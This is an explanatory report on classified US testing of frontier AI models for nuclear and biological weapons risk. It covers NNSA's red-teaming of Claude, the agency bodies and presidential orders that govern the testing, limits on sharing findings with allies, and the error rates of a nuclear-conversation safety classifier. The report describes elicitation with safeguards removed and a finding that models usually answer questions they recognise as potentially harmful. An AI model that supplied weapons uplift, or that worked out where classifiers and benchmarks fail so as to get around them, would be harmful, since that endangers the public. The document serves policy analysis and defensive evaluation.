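# Classified testing of frontier AI models for nuclear and biological risk, and whether allies can receive the findings

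## What is classified testing of AI models, and who does it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them before release, and several governments now do too. Governments want to know, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Some of this testing is public. The rest is classified, meaning it is done under the secrecy rules for military and intelligence work, because a serious test of weapons knowledge needs questions and answers that governments already keep secret. Most of the publicly known examples of classified testing are American. The results also matter to many other countries, where people use the same few models and governments have to decide what to do about them.

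### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do. France's evaluation institute advises testers to settle early which decision an evaluation will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. This advice appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a round-up of recent work by government testers. In weapons testing the decision is usually whether a developer should release a model, and with what safeguards.

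The testers then need tasks, the simplest of which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes its draft guidance on these automated benchmarks. The benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but a high score mostly shows that the model knows facts, and building a weapon is a long job that takes more than facts. So testers add open-ended problems that take many steps, and red-teaming, in which an expert acts as an adversary and tries to make the model do harm.

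Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal learns only that the safeguard held on that attempt, not what the model would have written without it. For this reason developers frequently give the US government's testing centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Elicitation also covers how long the model may reason, which software tools it has, how many tries it gets, and how often the tester rewrites the instructions after a poor answer.

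These settings affect results more than an outsider might expect. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, testing its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to make things up about a text it was given. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), a fact sheet on the founding of a network of such institutes, reports one lesson from the trial, that small differences in method can affect the results. This happened even though the subjects were harmless and all the partners were cooperating. A government that receives only another government's verdict on a model ("low risk", say), without the method behind it, has little basis for judging that verdict.

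The model's answers then have to be graded. Singapore's institute discusses combining fixed rules, other language models and human judges, and checking how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. For weapons questions, the human judge has to be an expert, because a fluent answer can be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice, and wrong instructions might set a would-be attacker back.

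Evaluators use the graders' results to judge uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of causing harm over what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a trial in which two groups attempt the same harmless stand-in task, one with the model and one with only ordinary internet access. Suppose 20% of the people without the model succeed and 35% of those with it do, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 17 points either way, so the trial could not rule out that the model made no difference. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 9 points, which is enough to detect an effect but not to estimate its size with much confidence.

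Testers have not settled how to do this well. The US centre asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, and comments are open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.) For nuclear weapons, testers also have to rely more on expert opinion, because nobody can let either group attempt the real task.

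### What secrecy changes

Much of the need for secrecy comes from grading the model's answers. A model may assemble an answer about weapons entirely from public material, and the answer may be right or wrong. If an official with access to the real information marks it correct, the official confirms a secret. A table of scores would also show an adversary which of the model's answers to trust. The questions are sensitive too, because a well-chosen question reveals what weapons experts think is hard.

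This is a bigger obstacle in the nuclear field than in most others. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes nuclear risk management as "uniquely complex" because the field is heavily regulated and the information is sensitive. It adds that this leaves uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build. The Forum's preliminary research also suggests that AI speeds up existing threats to nuclear infrastructure more than it creates new ones. If so, testers need to measure how much a model speeds up a threat, which is harder than establishing whether it creates one.

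A classified test has the same parts as an ordinary evaluation but takes place under different conditions. It has to be held in rooms that a security authority has approved, with controlled entry and normally no phones. Securing the computers is harder, because anything typed into a public chatbot goes to its maker's servers, so a tester who typed in a secret question would leak it. The model therefore has to run on machines that the government has approved for secrets, cut off from the open internet. This can distort the results slightly, because a model may do worse without the web search that ordinary users have.

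In the best-known case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, started red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic said it believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before.

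Classified testing also changes who the testers are. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that in its case they were NNSA's own staff, who spent a year on the work before the two sides began developing safeguards together. Everyone involved needs a security clearance, and few people have both a clearance and long experience getting the best out of a language model. A two-group uplift trial is hard to run on a secret task, because the participants it most needs are outsiders with no special knowledge, and a government has no reason to show them the task. Officials can set an unclassified task and keep only the grading secret, but the test is then further from the real concern.

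Finally, the test report is also classified. Even the model's developer may be unable to read all of it unless it employs people with the right security clearance, and access is harder still for a foreign institute.

### Levels, clearance, need to know and originator control

Governments sort secrets by the damage that disclosure would do. American officials mark a document Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and most everyday government paperwork is Official. The United States also has a separate legal category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data.

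A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a given level. To see a particular document, that person must also need it for their work, a rule called need to know. Under originator control, whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the government or agency that produced it.

A hypothetical example without AI shows how classified information is shared. An office in a defence ministry writes a four-page paper on the weak points of a commercial port and marks it Secret. When an official in the transport ministry asks for a copy, the defence office checks that she has a Secret clearance and that port security is part of her job, then sends the paper over an approved network. She reads it in an approved room. A colleague with the same clearance may not read it because he works on railways. A week later,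 a harbour authority in a friendly country, whose port has the same design, asks her for a copy. She thinks it should have one, but the paper belongs to the defence office, so she has to ask that office first. If two paragraphs came from another country's intelligence service, the defence office has to ask that service for permission or remove them.

One slow reply is enough to leave the harbour authority with nothing, even if nobody is being obstructive. A report on an AI model can have more owners than the port paper, since one agency may write the questions, another may run the test and a third may supply the intelligence about who would want a nuclear or biological weapon.

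### The bodies involved

NNSA has the nuclear expertise and authority to judge whether a model's answer comes close to a real secret, which no civilian AI body could do alone.

The US government's main contact point for AI companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order to replace the words "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order. Most of the center's published work uses the name CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google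 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments.

CAISI's own leading role, however, is in unclassified evaluations, such as those for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is also meant to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. It puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre still issues guidance on how to test, including a public draft on measuring uplift, but outsiders are waiting for its results on particular models.

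CAISI reaches the cleared experts through a taskforce it convenes, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten Energy Department laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

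The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was a founding member of TRAINS and has since taken a larger role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The order behind that programme, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered", but the secret benchmark it requires measures cyber skills, not weapons knowledge.

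The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It lists evaluating risks to national security and "sharing findings with allies" among its tasks, but does not state the terms for sharing.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links these institutes to their counterparts elsewhere. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. The members wanted a common technical understanding of AI risks, shared testing methods and less duplicated effort. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and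 evaluations driven forward* (2025). Its first guidance document, finished in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers testing methods such as choosing benchmarks, eliciting a model's abilities and keeping logs.

When the Network launched, its members agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. A classified finding is neither for anyone without access to it. The Canadian institute has since argued for "maximum transparency" about the purpose and method of an evaluation, with an exception for sensitive details in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber testing. The exception is sensible, but it covers most of what another government would need to check a finding about weapons.

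The governments best able to judge these risks, above all the United States, hold their findings in a form that most other institutes are not allowed to read. Another institute in the Network can test the same model, but on nuclear questions it will probably lack the information needed to check the model's answers. It can also ask CAISI in Washington for the US findings. CAISI may well want to help, but it may not have the authority to share them.

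## Who runs classified testing in the United States, and who sees the results?

Whether CAISI can pass on a finding depends partly on who ordered the test and who controls the report. Presidents have set most of these rules through memoranda and executive orders, which a successor can cancel unilaterally. President Trump rewrote the rules in the first week of June 2026. The two documents he signed that week discuss AI in hacking and defence at length, but their public texts don't mention nuclear or biological weapons.

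### The 2024 memorandum

Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25 and signed on 24 October 2024, set the earlier division of labour. It assigned unclassified testing of frontier models before release to the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, including testing for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It made the Energy Department, working mainly through NNSA, responsible for nuclear risk, and the NSA responsible for classified tests of hacking ability.

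NNSA's instructions were the most detailed. It had 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly for nuclear and radiological risk, in both classified and unclassified settings, using Restricted Data and classified intelligence about threats. Biden wanted automated tests that staff would keep up to date, a system through which human experts could red-team a model, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly. The legal means matter because the developer would be lending its most valuable property to a weapons agency. NNSA then had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. Where appropriate, it would test the model again after extra training that might bring out more ability.

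At the end of 2024, chemical and biological testing was at an earlier stage than nuclear testing, which already had a responsible agency and a timetable. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations. The roadmap had to cover the scope and priority of the tests, and safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for offensive weapons work. The Energy Department also had 270 days to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run classified tests.

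All these deadlines fell after Biden left office, the earliest in February 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. He left the memorandum itself in place for more than 16 months. On 5 June 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and the guidance attached to it.

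### The Action Plan and CAISI's agreements

While NSM-25 was still in force, the Trump administration kept the testing centre but renamed it CAISI and changed its emphasis. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The plan states policy but does not bind agencies as an order would.

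CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. NIST links the new terms to the Action Plan and to directives from the commerce secretary. The terms cover joint research and testing before and after release, and experts from other agencies may take part.

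It is hard to tell how much of this work is classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which shows only that it is possible. NIST also did not break down the 40-plus evaluations that CAISI had completed by then, so the total could include many classified weapons tests or none.

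### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before he rescinded NSM-25. Most of the order concerns defending computer systems. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, sets up a testing programme that begins with a classified benchmark.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a secret process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST does not share the lead. The order does not mention the Energy Department.

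The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting a few other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as both, which would have the director set the threshold and decide which models meet it.

A developer can choose to ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can also choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it early. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access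 for up to 30 days in September.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A month is probably enough for automated benchmarks and some red-teaming, but it would be tight for a trial with human participants if the programme expanded to cover weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order's possible gaps include a review too short to find the risks and developers declining to take part. The order also has no provision for what happens if testers find something alarming just before the review ends.

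Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot stop the NSA from labelling it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that only the handover of access is optional, and that the NSA decides on the label through a classified benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest.

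The limit applies only to section 3 and does not reduce the government's powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December 2026), VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the legal basis for stopping them, so it is unclear whether officials gave orders or made requests that companies preferred not to refuse. Either way, the programme is less voluntary in practice than section 3 suggests.

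### What now governs nuclear and biological tests

Section 3 covers only hacking, not nuclear or biological risk, and NSPM-11 does not fill that gap, at least in public. Most of NSPM-11 concerns getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

Two of its provisions might affect who tests AI models for weapons risk. Trump ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by 3 September 2026, and it may well assign responsibility for nuclear and biological testing. He also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Judging by the context, these methods are for systems that the government uses. They would test whether a model is reliable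 and secure enough for an analyst or a soldier to use, not whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

Testing AI models for nuclear risk has a basis in statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Energy Department control of Restricted Data, so any test that uses real weapons information needs the department's involvement, whatever the president has signed. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he cancelled an instruction to test but did not remove NNSA's legal power to do so.

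Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data and no single agency in charge of its secrets. The publicly known basis for biological testing is CAISI's mandate for unclassified evaluations, the TRAINS Taskforce and agreements with developers. CAISI's mandate, as NIST publishes it, does not mention nuclear weapons, which fits the division of labour Biden set out in 2024.

NNSA and CAISI can keep testing as long as developers cooperate. But no published rule now requires them to test a particular model for nuclear or biological risk, to finish by a certain date or to report what they find. The classified annex may contain such a rule, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows it. If there is no such rule, the tests could lapse without an announcement.

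### The August framework and what has changed since

The White House finished the voluntary framework for hacking tests around its deadline at the start of August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced it gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. The White House also did not disclose the document or the start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

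One feature that did become public is that the White House left out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The government can test these models without the developer's permission once they are released, so the omission may matter less than it seems. By then, though, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out their safeguards. Biden had included open-weight models among those NNSA should be able to move into its secure facilities.

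The NSA wants access to more models than it has. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, DiMolfetta reported. In April, the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA soon became one of the three lead agencies on the benchmark.

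*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June. The administration had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A government that tests models by agreement with developers can lose access to them over an unrelated contract dispute.

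Since then the intelligence agencies have become more prominent. Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Task Force. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. He also says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. That may be true for hacking, but the NSA has no special expertise in weapon design or pathogens, so even if its testers are very good at getting answers out of a model, they need other experts to assess those answers.

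CAISI's new name, CAISSI, matters less. Trump signed the order behind it on 29 September 2026, and the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page describes that order as a change in terminology.

### Who sees the results

The table compares the testing section of NSM-25 with the public rules that have applied since June 2026.

| Audience | NSM-25 (rescinded) | Public rules since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
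| CAISI | Other agencies' test results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules | No published duty to share with it |
| Developers | Findings and advice on fixes, through CAISI | Results of the hacking benchmark, "as appropriate" |
| The President | Reports from CAISI and the Energy Department at least once a year | No published duty to report |
| Congress | No duty to report | No duty to report |
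| The public | No duty to publish | No duty to publish, and a pause in CAISI's reports |

The most important change for foreign AI institutes is that CAISI, their normal contact in Washington, no longer has a published right to NNSA's test results. The 30-day rule required NNSA to send CAISI those results, so CAISI would at least have known about them, even if secrecy rules kept back some of the detail. CAISI may still hear about nuclear tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes the Energy Department, but it can share with allies only the findings it receives.

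The requirement for a yearly nuclear report to the President is also gone. The Energy Department had to summarise each evaluation, advise whether anyone needed to act, and judge whether its own testing methods were good enough. Another government would most want to know that last judgement before relying on a result.

Whether developers see the results depends on how the order's words "as appropriate" are interpreted. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share an assessment with them. The NSA has a reason to share the details, because a developer that does not learn why its model crossed the threshold will struggle to fix it. It also has a reason to withhold them, because a detailed explanation would reveal parts of the benchmark.

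Congress can ask for more than the table suggests. Its intelligence committees oversee the NSA, its armed services committees oversee NNSA, and both can hold classified briefings. But they have to know what to ask about, and they cannot discuss the answers in public. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. Biden's NSM-25 was no better, since its reports on testing went to the White House. The Congressional Research Service points out that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also made no provision for public transparency.

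Allied governments do not appear among the recipients in either period. In NSM-25, Biden asked agencies reviewing their rules on using AI to consider barriers to sharing AI models and insights with allies. In NSPM-11, Trump asked the State Department for a strategy that includes sharing some findings with allies, but those findings come from intelligence analysis of foreign AI. An ally might therefore receive an American assessment of a Chinese model but nothing about the American models its citizens use.

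### The argument over publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. The instruction came amid worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The order had also caused a dispute, because some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue testing and working with other agencies.

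The pause has had at least one exception. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s story. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or somebody waived it.

Budd (2026) objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had shown how Chinese models compare with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked only that the administration allow publication "to the extent possible". He argues well for publishing comparisons and security flaws, but he hardly addresses weapons results, and officials could accept his whole argument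 without publishing any of them.

The case for secrecy is strongest there. Suppose three popular chatbots all refuse to help with biological weapons, and CAISI reports that one of them, with its safeguards removed, is far more useful than the others. Even if the report contains no test questions or answers, someone planning an attack now knows which chatbot's safeguards are worth trying to break. If the model is unreleased, foreign intelligence services also learn which model to steal. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption. Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out what the government can and cannot detect.

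If CAISI announced only the models it found safe, readers could infer which ones it found dangerous. This makes a blanket pause on publishing easier to defend, at least for weapons results on named models. The same reason does not apply to how many models the government has tested for nuclear or biological risk, which agencies took part, or how they measured uplift on harmless tasks.

A chemistry test published in October shows that some results can be released safely. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with CAISI on 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Even when a model identified a question as potentially harmful, it usually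 answered. Scale withheld the questions, mainly so that future models could not be trained on them. The test is weak evidence that officials would allow the release of results from a classified test, because the government chose the subject, a company released the results, and none of the material seems to have been secret.

The Federation of American Scientists instead wants outside experts to check the NSA's work without making it public. In the federation's October paper, Liu argues that nobody with the right expertise can currently catch the NSA's errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or one run by the non-profit MITRE, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.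 Adding an assessor would take time and money, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

The proposal addresses one kind of bias well, because the centres would have no stake in whether a developer's model passes. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be slower to tell the agency that its benchmark is wrong. Applying the idea to nuclear testing would be harder still. The obvious candidates are the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which are also federally funded research centres, but NNSA oversees them. An assessor from outside the laboratories and NNSA would need access to Restricted Data, which few people outside the government and its contractors have.

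## How has the US nuclear agency tested frontier models?

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and on using that material to generate energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so it covers far more than the documents the US government keeps secret. Ordinary information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person is a student using library books. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule.

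### Can a model's answer be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model trained only on public material could combine it into an explanation that counts as Restricted Data, even though the parts are public. They consider open-weight models a harder case. The developer of a closed model can filter what the model writes, but if users can extract weapons information from an open-weight model's files, the files themselves might be Restricted Data.

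Information stays in the category until the government decides to release it, even if a chatbot has written it. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense departments decide together, and the President settles disagreements, according to the text of the act on govinfo.

Producing Restricted Data is not in itself a crime, but communicating it is if the person intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson think a court might readily find that an AI developer had reason to believe this, especially if the developer had publicly warned that its models could pose nuclear risks. That would be perverse, because being open about the danger would make a company easier to prosecute.

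The developer's more immediate problem is that it cannot tell which answers are secret. Asking the government may start a legal dispute, as it did for a magazine in 1979.

### The *Progressive* case

The journalist Howard Morland wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. He pieced it together from public material and interviews. The magazine's editor sent a draft to the Energy Department to have the technical parts checked, according to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, a textbook chapter. The government responded by going to court to stop publication.

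Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He accepted that some of the information might be public, but said the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant facts and guess correctly, citing the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. A language model is trained on far more text than Morland had read, so the judge's reasoning applies at least as well to a model that can tell good sources from bad ones.

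Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he worried that it could help "a medium size nation" avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner. In today's terms, he was estimating uplift, and his estimate was higher for a government than for an amateur.

The case also shows how an expert's confirmation can give away a secret. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the wartime atomic bomb, swore in an affidavit for the government that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. Anyone who already had Morland's draft now knew from Bethe that the journalist's reconstruction was substantially right. The government's lawyers told the court that some of their secret filings were more sensitive than the article itself, according to *H-Bomb Scientists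 Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time. An NNSA expert who marks a model's answers gives the same kind of confirmation as Bethe, potentially for every answer in the test.

The ruling is a weak precedent. The magazine asked the judge to reconsider because the information was already public, as the U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin recorded in a later ruling. Other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up, and the article ran in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government may treat privately produced information as born secret. Zhang and Henderson say there is a "high chance" that the law would hold a model liable for such an output, but one preliminary injunction can't support that much confidence. Still, no developer would want to be the test case,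 so a company that wants to know whether its model can design a nuclear weapon has good reason to let NNSA ask the questions.

### Red-teaming Claude

Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear risk itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with Claude Opus 4, dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet that April and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic prepared the models for government use through Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud computing for classified work. Wendin Smith, who ran counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, said the agency needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed "nuclear or radiological risks". Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and are much easier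 to make than nuclear weapons.

The models ran in a top secret environment, but approval for Top Secret material does not automatically cover Restricted Data. In June 2026, more than two years after the testing began, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data, also with Amazon. A smaller system could have been approved earlier, so the 2024 testers may not have had to keep Restricted Data out of their prompts. If they did have to, they could have used it only to judge the answers. Their questions would have been less specific, and they might have underestimated how much the model could help someone who already knew a lot.

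NNSA's new cloud is for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for the agency's part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not mention testing commercial models for weapons risk, though the cloud would remove one obstacle to doing so.

NNSA gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" on the results, according to the system card. Anthropic might learn, for example, that a new model did worse than the previous one in some broad area, but presumably not which of its answers were right. This protects classified information, but the people who train Claude have to work on its weaknesses without seeing them in detail.

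### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier together as a safeguard, and they announced it on 21 August 2025. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email.

NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, an approach that might also work with allies. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.

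Anthropic reports that checking the classifier was harder, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' private conversations. They therefore used made-up conversations for the test. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 others, some harmful and some harmless.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives that figure. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

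In Anthropic's reported test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected this.

These figures are enough to estimate the mix of prompts in the test. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses were its only errors, amounting to 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that is about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

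Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample to support a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. The detection rate is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. Both figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because Anthropic refined it over several rounds of feedback and does not say whether the final test used new prompts.

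The 96% figure also does not measure how dangerous Claude is, because the classifier identifies only what a conversation is about, not whether Claude's reply would be correct or useful to someone building a weapon.

### What the error rates mean for a million conversations

Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That share is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published one. There would be 100 harmful conversations, and at the tested rate the classifier would catch about 95 and miss about five. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test could not pin down:

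| Share of harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of all flags that are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the test result) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 3.7% (the most the test allows) | about 37,000 | 0.3% |

If one in 1,000 conversations were harmful, a million conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the classifier would flag about 948 and miss 52. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 9% of all the conversations it flagged would be harmful.

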